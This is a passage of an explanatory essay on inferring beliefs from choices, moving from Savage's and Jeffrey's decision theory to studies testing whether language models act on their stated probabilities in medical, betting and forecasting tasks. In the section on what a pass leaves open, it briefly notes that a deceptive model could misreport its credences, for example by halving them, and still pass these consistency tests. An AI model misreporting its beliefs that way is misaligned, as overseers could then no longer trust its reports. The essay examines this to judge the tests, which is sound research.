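Offering her more bets does not help. She would pay up to 0.20 for a ticket on a good harvest whether her credence in *A* is 0.8 and *k* is 1, or her credence is 0.5 and *k* is 4. Her two prices add up to 1, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against her. The same thing happens with any number of states. Write *P*(*s*) for an agent's credence in state *s*, and *U*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) for the utility of what the act *f* gives her in that state. For any other probabilities *Q* that are positive in the same states,

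$$\sum_s P(s)\,U(s,f(s)) = \sum_s Q(s)\left[\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}\,U(s,f(s))\right]$$

An agent with credences *Q* and the utilities in square brackets would therefore rank every act the same way as the first agent. An observer who knows nothing about the utilities can choose almost any *Q*.

### When the value of an outcome depends on the state

This is the problem of state-dependent utility, and it affects even Savage's theorem. One of Savage's postulates, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls State Neutrality, is supposed to keep utilities the same in every state, but it requires only that learning the state not change the *ranking* of outcomes. A farmer with *k* equal to 4 satisfies this postulate because she prefers more money to less whether or not her harvest fails. She can satisfy Savage's other postulates too, and his theorem then assigns her a credence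 of 0.8 when her actual credence is 0.5.

An observer could try to remove the dependence by describing outcomes in more detail, so that "£1 after a failed harvest" and "£1 after a good one" are different outcomes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this adds to the impossible acts Savage's theory has to include, such as one that leads to "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold.

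Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, instead asked for the person's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and required her actual preferences to be consistent with these. A simplified version would ask the farmer what she would pay for the ticket if the chance of a failed harvest were exactly one half. If she answers 0.80, money must be worth four times as much to her after a failed harvest as after a good one, and her actual price of 0.80 implies a credence of 0.5. If she answers 0.50, money is worth the same to her either way, and her actual price implies a credence of 0.8.

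Their axioms did not fully solve the problem because they depend on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability and so do not guarantee a unique credence, as *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out. That paper develops another set of axioms, by Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises that result. It assumes that, within each state, preferences over acts agree with preferences over lotteries whose prizes combine a state and an outcome, such as "the harvest fails and I have £100".

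All of these methods need the person to answer questions about hypothetical situations. That may be acceptable for a farmer who understands the question. Researchers can easily write "suppose the probability of illness is 0.5" into a language model's prompt, but they would have to assume that the model values outcomes the same way with or without that sentence.

### Preferences that fit two probability functions

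Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, published in 1965, avoids Savage's impossible acts. Its agents have preferences over propositions, including propositions about what they themselves do. The desirability of a proposition *X* is an average over the different ways $X_i$ in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if *X* is true:

$$Des(X) = \sum_i Des(X_i)\,P(X_i \mid X)$$

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that preferences meeting certain conditions fit a probability function and a desirability function of this kind. But the probability function is usually not unique. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same preferences can fit two probability functions that differ even on which of two propositions is more likely.

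This is easy to show with numbers. Suppose someone gives sunshine tomorrow a probability of 0.40 and a desirability of 3, and gives no sunshine a probability of 0.60 and a desirability of −2. Now define a new pair of functions:

$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\bigl(1 + 0.2\,Des(X)\bigr), \qquad Des'(X) = \frac{Des(X)}{1 + 0.2\,Des(X)}$$

| | *P* | *Des* | *P′* | *Des′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 0.40 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.88 |
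| No sunshine | 0.60 | −2 | 0.36 | −3.33 |
| Either | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Sunshine is less likely than not under *P* and more likely than not under *P′*. Yet the preferences are identical, because *Des′* rises whenever *Des* does. The new functions also satisfy Jeffrey's equation, since the product of probability and desirability is unchanged for every proposition. The only restriction is that every proposition's desirability must be above −5, so that its new probability is positive. If an agent's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, no adjustment like this works, and the probabilities are unique.

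Jeffrey's agents do reveal something about their probabilities. One of Bolker's conditions, called Impartiality, gives a test for whether two incompatible and equally desirable propositions, *p* and *q*, are equally probable. Suppose *r* is a better proposition that is incompatible with both. If an agent is indifferent between "*p* or *r*" and "*q* or *r*", she must think *p* and *q* equally likely. Otherwise she would prefer the combination in which *r* had the larger share of the probability. (Jeffrey wrote of this condition, "The axiom is there because we need it".) The formulas above don't change the test's results, because they multiply the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same number. But the test doesn't settle how probable a good possibility is compared with a bad one, which is the comparison that matters most when a doctor or an AI has to decide about an illness.

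The lack of a unique probability function is unwelcome to economists who think that only choices can reveal beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right not to extract a unique function from preferences alone, and adds separate conditions on an agent's judgments about which propositions are more likely. Richard Bradley gets uniqueness by adding preferences about conditional statements. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, treats the lack of uniqueness as a built-in form of imprecise probability.

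### Agents that may be irrational

So far the agents have all maximised something. If an observer also doubts that the agent is rational, more explanations fit its behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for AI systems that try to learn what humans want by watching them. The paper describes a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each state, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

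"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Whatever the reward is, there is a planner, meaning a rule that turns rewards into behaviour, that produces the behaviour observed. More observation would not reveal the reward, because the theorem holds even if the observer can predict the person perfectly.

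When many explanations fit, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves that way. Another is that the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. A program for either needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour.

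Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing both parts of an explanation leaves its complexity almost unchanged. If a person seems to want *R* and to pursue it fairly well, it is about equally simple to suppose that they want the opposite of *R* and pursue it terribly. They argue informally, and call it a conjecture, that the reasonable explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to include how strong each bias is, for example why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

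Their paper is about rewards, but it also applies to credences, because a person's false beliefs are part of the planner. The medical assistant that advised against a test could have had the patient's utilities and a low credence in the illness, or distorted utilities and a higher credence. On this account, it could also have wanted the patient to suffer, believed that the test would cause the most suffering, and reliably chosen the option it liked least.

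Nobody would take that explanation seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people routinely judge one another's preferences and often reach the same conclusions. They infer that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a normal mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough to infer preferences from behavior.

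Researchers who study language models also have to make assumptions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers preferences from a model's play in games by assuming a form for the utility function and a model of how the game will unfold. The same choice can fit different utilities under different credences, so *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses the model's stated probability as a stand-in for its credence when inferring utilities from medical decisions. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) avoids inferring utilities by writing them into the prompt. It also trains models to withhold a decision when a utility is missing, because the evidence may then support a probability without determining what to do.

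### Testing a stated probability without knowing the utilities

Yamin and colleagues test whether the probability a model states could be its credence, which is easier than inferring the credence from the model's choices. They ask whether any roughly rational agent, whatever its utilities, could hold that probability as its credence and still make the same choices as the model. If none could, either the stated probability is not the model's credence or the model is not even roughly rational.

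Their definition of a near-rational agent allows for choices that are partly random. Let *x* be the description of a patient, and let θ be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise. The agent forms a credence $P_S(\theta \mid x)$ and then picks a probability $\lambda_a$ for each action *a*, so as to maximise

$$\sum_a \lambda_a \sum_\theta P_S(\theta \mid x)\,u(a,\theta) \; - \; C(\lambda)$$

The first part is expected utility. The second part, *C*, is a strictly convex function that penalizes some mixtures of actions more than others and ensures that there is exactly one best mixture. The definition also requires that the agent's credences vary enough between cases to change how at least two actions compare. Economists call such an agent a perturbed utility maximizer.

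For one choice of *C*, the agent becomes more likely to take an action as its expected utility rises, by the same formula that turns a language model's raw scores into token probabilities. With the utilities of the medical example, where testing is better than not testing by 60*p* − 10 points, and a moderate amount of randomness, the agent would order the test with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(60p-10)/10}}$$

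This is 0.33 at a credence of 0.05, exactly 0.5 at the old threshold of one sixth, and 0.80 at a credence of 0.40. Another choice of *C* gives an agent that dislikes departing from a default behaviour, much as developers penalise a language model during later training for drifting too far from its earlier version. Other choices give agents that guard against the worst of several possible utility functions, or that limit how much attention they use.

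The utility *u*(*a*, θ) can depend on the patient's health in any way, so a near-rational agent could, like the farmer, care much more about what happens in one state than in the other. But Yamin and colleagues do not let utility depend on the description *x*. If they did, they could explain anything the agent does without attributing any beliefs about illness to it, by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever it does with each description and 0 to everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a person who is rewarded for whatever they do works the same way.

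The restriction is partly a convention. A model might diagnose heart disease more readily in older patients because it considers them more likely to be ill, or because it considers a missed diagnosis worse for them. Older patients are in fact ill more often, so its diagnoses would carry information about illness in both cases, and Yamin and colleagues choose to count that information as part of its belief. As a result, the test can wrongly flag an honest model. Suppose a model accurately reports credences that ignore age, and favours diagnosis in older patients only because a missed diagnosis is worse for them. It will fail the test because its diagnoses predict illness better than its stated probabilities do.

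### Two conditions

One condition, sufficiency, is that once an observer knows the agent's credence, the agent's action should carry no further information about whether the patient is ill. This follows from the definition of a near-rational agent, whose choice depends on the description only through its credence. Anything else that affects the choice is random and unrelated to the patient's health.

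Suppose a model states a probability of 0.30 for each of 100 patients and diagnoses the illness in 40 of them. If 12 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60 are ill, the rate is 30% in both groups, and the diagnosis adds no information beyond the stated probability. If 24 of the 40 but only 6 of the other 60 are ill, the rates are 60% and 10%. The diagnoses then reflect something about the patients that the stated probability left out, and Yamin and colleagues write that such an agent must "know more than they say".

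A model can satisfy sufficiency without being calibrated. If 24 of the 40 were ill and 36 of the other 60, the true rate would be 60% in both groups, so the model's 0.30 would be badly wrong, but the model might still sincerely hold it. A model's attitude to risk also cannot explain a failure of sufficiency. Yamin and colleagues prove that the condition also holds for agents who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people overweight losses and distort probabilities, because those agents' choices still depend on the description only through their credences.

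A model that stated random probabilities and made random diagnoses would meet the sufficiency condition. A monotonicity condition therefore also requires choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

For each action, let $d_a$ be its utility if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy. In the medical example this is 60 − 90, or −30, for testing and 10 − 100, or −90, for not testing. Testing does better relative to not testing when the patient is ill, so the agent should test more often as the probability of illness rises. For any number of actions, take two credences *p* and *p′*, with *p′* the higher. Let *q* and *q′* be the agent's choice probabilities at these credences, and *v* and *v′* the lists of expected utilities. Each set of choice probabilities is the best one at its own credence, so

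$$q \cdot v - C(q) \ge q' \cdot v - C(q') \quad \text{and} \quad q' \cdot v' - C(q') \ge q \cdot v' - C(q)$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. When we add the two inequalities, the costs cancel and leave (*q′* − *q*) · (*v′* − *v*) ≥ 0. With two states, the expected utilities change by exactly (*p′* − *p*)*d*, which gives

$$\sum_a q'_a\, d_a \ge \sum_a q_a\, d_a$$

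With three actions, the share of each action does not have to rise or fall steadily. Suppose a model can diagnose a patient as ill, diagnose the patient as healthy, or defer, and makes these invented choices:

| Stated probability | Healthy | Defer | Ill | Index with *d* = 0, 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.10 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

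Deferral rises and then falls, but the index in the last column rises throughout, so the choices pass. Yamin and colleagues don't know the real values of *d*, so they search by computer for the values that make the smallest step in the index as large as possible. In this example, the search would give deferral a value of about 0.43 and the smallest step would be 0.37. This smallest step is the score. It is positive if some utilities make the index rise at every step, and negative if the index falls somewhere under any utilities.

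Any near-rational agent that states its own credences must meet both conditions. Yamin and colleagues prove the converse by constructing a suitable agent for any model that meets them. The agent's credences are the model's stated probabilities. If the model's choices are monotone, a theorem of Rockafellar's guarantees a cost function that makes those choices optimal for the agent. (The function may be convex without being strictly convex, which slightly loosens the definition.) If the model's choices also satisfy sufficiency, the agent will reproduce the whole pattern of stated probabilities, actions and illnesses. An observer who sees only that pattern and makes no assumptions about utilities therefore can't test anything beyond these two conditions.

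### What a pass leaves open

The conditions are much better at rejecting a stated probability than at confirming one. Suppose a model passes, then starts halving every probability before stating it. An observer can still tell the same cases apart, so sufficiency still holds. The order of the probabilities is unchanged, so monotonicity holds too, and the model passes again. The farmer's problem remains, because different utilities can still make up for different credences.

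A model that reversed its stated probabilities would also pass. If it diagnosed patients sensibly but stated 0.9 where it had previously stated 0.1, and 0.1 where it had stated 0.9, the search over *d* would find utilities that favor wrong diagnoses, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation again. In practice, a Brier score would expose this model, and the true diagnoses needed to compute it are already required by the test for sufficiency. But an accuracy score can't settle whether a model that halves its probabilities is misreporting its credences or honestly underestimating the risk.

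Yamin and colleagues say that passing is closer to a failure to refute the stated probabilities than to proof that the model holds them, and that it applies only to the kinds of cases they tested. They add that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass by stating false probabilities and acting as an agent with those credences would. Halving every stated probability would be even simpler, because the deceiver would not have to change its actions.

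### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested three models from 2025: GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1, and the much smaller Llama 4 Scout. Two of the four tasks used real data, on structural heart disease and on diabetes. The other two used probability models built by an expert in paediatrics, and asked whether a child had a fever and whether a crying infant had colic. Each task had 200 cases, each repeated five times.

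For each case, the researchers asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, so that the model could not match its decision to a number it had just given. The decision prompt asked whether the model could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition, and then what it would decide if it had to. The researchers combined the two answers into one of three actions: diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer.

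Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and task. The researchers estimated how much information the action gave about the patient's true condition beyond what the stated probability gave, and in every combination the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero. To find out how much this mattered, they trained a statistical model to predict the patient's condition from the stated probability, then trained it again with the action included. The table gives the percentage reduction in squared error from including the action.

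| | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4 | 9.9 | 22.4 | 14.6 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9 | −3.5 | 11.1 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 |

A 15% reduction would lower a squared error of 0.20 to 0.17. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This fairly describes the averages, but on heart disease the action improved predictions by roughly 10 to 22% for every model. However, only 8 of the 16 improvements were clearly above zero, so the failures of sufficiency often had little practical effect. An improvement of zero is not always a good sign, because a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would also score zero.

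Miscalibration does not explain the failures. When the researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities against the true outcomes, sufficiency still failed everywhere, and the estimated violation usually grew. This is not surprising, because their recalibration method can merge neighbouring probabilities into one value, losing information.

Noise is a more serious alternative to the idea that models know more than they state. When the researchers repeated the same question about the same patient, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.10 on average. A model that always acted on a credence of 0.30, but stated 0.20 once and 0.40 another time, would fail sufficiency without withholding anything. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies the same condition to a belief inferred from many outputs instead of one stated number, which should reduce the effect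 of this noise.

The models did better on monotonicity. Choices shifted steadily with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 others, the results were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same as the probability changed but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition, and the violation was small (a score of −0.011). On the crying task, Llama had both the highest monotonicity score, 0.266, and the largest estimated violation of sufficiency. Its decisions there followed its stated probabilities closely but also reflected much that those probabilities left out.

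Monotonicity is less impressive here than it would be with real stakes. The model diagnosed a patient just by answering yes or no when asked whether the patient was likely to have the condition, which is close to restating the probability less precisely. A decision about treatment, where both treating and not treating carry risks, would be a harder test of whether the model acts on the probability it states.

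Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated probabilities depended on the purpose given in the prompt. A rational agent's credence in an illness should be the same whatever the task. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that they would score its answer by squared error, a rule that rewards honest reporting. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed by about as much as they did when the original prompt was repeated. Llama's changed much more, by 0.22 on average, compared with a standard deviation of 0.10 under repetition.

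Their last test left decisions out altogether. They withheld one fact about a patient, such as an age group, and asked for the probability of illness without it. They then asked how likely each possible value of the missing fact was, and how likely illness would be given each value. The law of iterated expectation requires

$$P(\text{ill} \mid x) = \sum_j P(\text{ill} \mid x, z_j)\,P(z_j \mid x)$$

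where the $z_j$ are the possible values. This is the same calculation as in the earlier fever example. The language models' answers typically missed by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities, and no language model was consistently the best.

Models that did well on the decision tests did not always do well on this one. The decision tests compare one stated probability per patient with one action, so a model can pass them even if that probability conflicts with its answers to other questions about the same patient. A model could also give coherent probabilities and ignore them when it acts.

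## Do language models bet and decide in line with their stated probabilities?

An experimenter can avoid guessing what a model values by writing the payoffs into the prompt, as long as the model adopts them. Each stated probability then implies a particular bet or decision, which the experimenter can compare with the one the model makes. Pal and colleagues tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025 this way and found that they often bet against their own probabilities. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder studied mostly newer models and reached a much more favourable conclusion about whether models act in line with their stated probabilities.

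### Betting against a market

The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). Pal and colleagues first used a fair coin to check that the models could do the arithmetic of betting. They told each model that it had $100 and that the market probability of heads was 0.25, then asked how much it would bet and on which side.

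At that price, a dollar on heads wins $3 or loses $1. A bettor with a credence of 0.5 who stakes *x* dollars on heads has an expected wealth of

$$0.5(100+3x) + 0.5(100-x) = 100 + x$$

If her utility is linear, so that every dollar is worth the same to her, she should stake all $100. If her utility is logarithmic, each extra dollar is worth less the more she has, and she should maximise

$$0.5\ln(100+3x) + 0.5\ln(100-x)$$

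This is highest when 3/(100 + 3*x*) equals 1/(100 − *x*), which makes *x* one third of her money. Under the general rule, called the Kelly criterion, a bettor with logarithmic utility and credence *p* who faces a price *q* should stake a share (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) of her money on Yes if *p* is above *q*, and (*q* − *p*)/*q* on No if *p* is below *q*.

GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet exactly the right amount at both prices of heads (0.25 and 0.75) and with both utility functions. GPT-4o mini and Mistral did so with linear utility and came within about $20 with logarithmic utility. Llama bet on the right side, but its bets were off by $33 to $50. Only Gemma bet on the wrong side, in two of the four versions. The models got these results despite a mistake in the logarithmic prompt, which recommends betting $13.30 on No for a credence of 0.15 and a price of 0.25, whereas the Kelly criterion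 gives $40.

The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. All opened after the models' training data ended. One question asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. In one conversation, the model gave its probability, either as a stated number or through the token probabilities of T and F. In another conversation, it saw the question and the market's probability, which was 0.454 for this question, and had to bet on Yes or No.

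With logarithmic utility, most models would have come closer to their optimal bets by betting nothing, or by treating every question as a coin toss. Under either utility function and either way of measuring the probability, no model bet in the direction of its own probability more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models were inconsistent more than half the time. Still, the sides a model took with linear and with logarithmic utility had a correlation of about 90%, so the bets reflected something fairly stable that differed from the probabilities the models had given.

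### Does the market price explain the gap?

The market's probability appeared only in the betting prompt. A sensible forecaster who learns that the market's probability is 0.454 will usually move towards it, so the model's credence when it bet may differ from the one it reported earlier. This could easily explain bets of the wrong size, but it is a less plausible explanation for bets on the wrong side. A forecaster who starts at 0.70 and moves halfway to the market ends up at about 0.58, which still favours Yes.

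To switch sides, a model's probability would have to cross the market price. This could happen if the model started from the price and adjusted it. For example, it might lower 0.454 to 0.40 because companies rarely grow that fast, even though it would have said 0.60 without seeing the price. The 90% correlation doesn't rule this out, because the models saw the price under both utility functions. Asking the models for a probability after showing them the price would have revealed whether this happened.

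Random variation could also account for some of the mismatches. Suppose a model's probability varies around 0.50 from one conversation to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.10, about the spread that Yamin and colleagues found. If the price is 0.45, the probability will be above it in about 69% of conversations. A probability from one conversation and a bet from another will then favour the same side only 57% of the time, even if the model always bets in line with its probability at the time. If the price is 0.30, they will agree 95% of the time. With linear utility, a tiny change in credence can also reverse the whole bet. At a price of 0.454, a model should bet $100 on Yes if its credence is 0.46 but $100 on No if it is 0.45.

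However, random variation alone can't produce agreement below 50%. If both conversations have the same chance *a* of favouring Yes, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which is never less than one half. If Pal and colleagues scored the bets in the natural way, the GPT models' results therefore suggest a systematic difference between the two prompts.

It is not entirely clear how Pal and colleagues scored the bets in the Metaculus analysis. In the coin-toss experiment, they counted a bet as consistent if it was on the same side as the optimal bet, and they present the Metaculus analysis as a continuation of that experiment. But a figure caption describes the inconsistent bets as being against "the side in which they believe", which could mean the likelier outcome. Under that rule, some rational bets would count as errors. For example, if a model gives an event a probability of 0.60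 and the price is 0.80, a dollar on Yes loses 25 cents on average, while a dollar on No doubles on average. A rational model would therefore bet on No, even though Yes is likelier by its own estimate.

If they used the optimal side, as seems more likely, the 79% figure is valid, but it does not support the claim in their abstract that models often bet against their own "high-confidence predictions". A model that gives an event a probability of 0.90 and bets on Yes at a price of 0.95 has made a mistake, but it has still bet on the outcome it was confident of.

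### Searching for answers and giving them up

Pal and colleagues also tested choices that involve no market. They asked 400 trivia questions and measured each model's confidence in its answers. In a separate conversation, they asked the same questions and offered a search tool, telling the model to use it only if it was unsure. A consistent model can have any standard for "unsure", but it should search more often when it is less confident. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and computed the rank correlation between a group's confidence and the share of its questions that the model answered without searching. A correlation of 1 means that searching always became rarer as confidence rose.

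Most models had moderately positive scores. Mistral's was about zero when the researchers used its stated confidence, and so was Llama's when they used token probabilities. But using the tool carried no penalty and the prompt described it as reliably correct, so the models should have searched every time if the only goal was a right answer, and the instruction was the only reason not to.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded whether the model kept its answer after a user said it was wrong. The questions covered the output of short programs, obscure facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. The table gives the average rank correlation between confidence and keeping the answer. The researchers used repeated sampling only for the open models, because of its cost.

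| | Confidence from repeated sampling | Confidence from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 0.44 |
| Mistral Small | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The two columns can lead to opposite conclusions. On the factual questions, Llama scored 0.64 when confidence was measured by repeated sampling and −0.89 when it was measured by token probabilities. Llama's behaviour was the same in both cases, yet the first score suggests it is reasonably consistent and the second suggests it defends the answers it is least confident in. With only ten groups per score, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.65 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, but a difference this large between the two scores is hard to dismiss.

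Token probabilities are therefore a doubtful substitute for the credences that govern a model's choices. Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, used the term "revealed belief" for token probabilities measured without any bet or decision. These probabilities can differ widely from credences inferred from choices, as Llama's results show.

Better-calibrated models did not reliably behave more consistently. The rank correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17 across the three experiments and was negative in two of the four betting conditions. The correlation between consistency and task performance averaged 0.51. With only seven models, neither number is precise. Pal and colleagues think the gap probably comes partly from poor ways of measuring confidence and partly from fragile behaviour in the models. They add that a model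 may have no fixed internal confidence.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder did not rely on any single way of measuring a credence. They asked nine models for 16 different outputs on each of 500 cases, in each of three areas:

- Kidney screening: given a patient's profile from a US health survey, does the patient have chronic kidney disease, and should the patient be screened?
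- Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify hidden enemies: given the transcript so far, is a certain player a werewolf, and would the model vote to eliminate that player?
- Social-science forecasting: given the materials of a survey experiment, will the average response be higher in condition A than in condition B, and which condition deserves a follow-up?

Three of the outputs were reports of probability: a number, a choice among five ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision with no further instructions, and the remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. Take a bet that gains *r* points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Someone with a credence *p* who cares only about expected points should accept when *rp* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means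 when

$$p > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

At odds of 4 to 1, the threshold is 20%. A model should therefore make the same choice whether the prompt offers this bet, describes missing a case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or instructs the model to act when the probability is at least 20%. The researchers set *r* to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then assumed that each case has a latent belief, an unobserved number *z* between 0 and 1 that every output reflects with some noise. The stated probability varies randomly around *z*. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance that the model acts rises with *z*:

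$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \beta\left(\ln\frac{z}{1-z} - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

Here τ is the threshold at which the model acts half the time, and β measures how sharply its behaviour changes around that threshold. If τ is 0.20 and β is 2, the model acts with probability 0.16 when *z* is 0.10, 0.50 when *z* is 0.20 and 0.88 when *z* is 0.40.

Smolin and Wilder require each decision to become steadily more likely as *z* rises, and *z* to account for everything the 16 outputs have in common. These restrictions matter because if outputs could depend on *z* in any way, a single number could encode any behaviour, and good predictions would be uninformative.

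They estimated β, τ and the other parameters from some of the cases and tested the fit on cases they had set aside. They inferred *z* from a model's three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success mainly by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, with 0.5 expected by chance and 1 for perfect prediction. For the most capable models, concordance was between about 0.8 and 0.95 in all three areas, and the predictions explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variance in the outputs. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. Giving each case two latent numbers, or relating *z* to the outputs with more flexible curves, made no noticeable difference.

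The predictions also carried over to new situations. The researchers fitted the model on two ways of presenting a decision, or on two areas, and predicted choices in the third. For the most capable language models, predictions were still highly accurate even when both the presentation and the area were new.

For the best models, a single stated probability was nearly as informative as all the other outputs together, recovering over 90% of the concordance above chance. For example, if the full set of answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.86, the stated probability would recover 0.36 of the 0.40 above chance (0.50), or 90%. Weaker models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries of their other answers.

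These are strong results, but concordance is easier when the cases are very different. A model will give different answers for an elderly patient with diabetes and a healthy 25-year-old on almost any question about kidney disease, and it can rank them without having a precise credence about either.

### When the presentation changes the threshold

Concordance also doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers, so, like Yamin and colleagues' two conditions, it can't detect a model that halves every probability before stating it. Smolin and Wilder could check the scale because they tied *z* to the stated probability and specified the thresholds in their prompts. If a model follows instructions and acts on its stated probabilities, its estimated τ should be 0.20 whenever the prompt implies a threshold of 20%.

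GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models they tested, came closest to this. Qwen3 32B and the small Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their thresholds changed when the prompt presented an equivalent decision differently, which is known as a framing effect. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same choice in another form. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, since a risk-averse agent might well be more cautious about bets.

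A model's bets can be predictable from its stated probabilities even when the two look incoherent. For example, a model might turn down a bet at 2 to 1 on an event it gives a probability of 60%, but accept such bets whenever its stated probability is above 65%. An observer who has learned this can predict its choices. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief in this sense without holding them as probabilities. An observer could then use the stated numbers to infer which events the model finds more likely, but couldn't put them straight into an expected-utility calculation. The strongest models' stated probabilities come much closer to being usable in that way, at least for the thresholds tested, none of which was above one third.

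### Credences that differ between conversations

So far "the model's credence" has meant a single number for each question. But a model randomly samples the text of its reasoning, so one run may include a consideration that another omits. Smolin and Wilder therefore distinguish the model, a fixed set of trained weights, from an instance, which is the model together with the text of a particular conversation.

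They took 30 cases from each area and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each case, without giving a number. They then continued each passage five times and asked for a probability, which gave 750 answers for each model in each area. The answers depended on the reasoning that came before them, and the choice of passage typically explained about half of the variation between answers on the same case.

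The same was true of decisions. The researchers replayed a passage before each of the 16 questions and used some of the answers to predict others. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same passage. They were still well above chance when the answers followed different passages, so instances of one model have much in common.

This matters for any study that asks for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another, as Pal and colleagues did in their betting and search experiments and Yamin and colleagues did with medical cases. Such studies compare one instance's probability with another instance's choice, so some of the mismatches they find will occur even though each instance acted on its own credence.

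### Decisions with known costs

A mismatch between a stated probability and a choice can also come from bad arithmetic. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed a task that can distinguish this cause from others. They gave a model a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and asked whether a new case would have a positive outcome. They built the tables so that each question had a correct probability. In separate conversations, they asked the model for its probability and for a decision under each of nine sets of costs, which implied probability thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9.

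A consistent model answers yes until the threshold passes its credence, then answers no at every higher threshold. If it answers yes up to 0.4 and no from 0.5 onwards, its revealed credence is between 0.4 and 0.5. If it answers yes at 0.4, no at 0.5 and yes again at 0.7, no single credence fits its choices. The table shows how often models switched exactly once.

| | No features | Five features |
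|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 100% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 85% | 84% |
| Llama 4, with reasoning | 100% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.6, no reasoning | 71% | 45% |

In the cases with a single switch point, revealed credences followed stated probabilities closely for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 with reasoning, and less closely for the others. This comparison overstates how well the weaker models did, because it leaves out every case whose choices fit no credence, including more than half of the cases for Qwen with five features.

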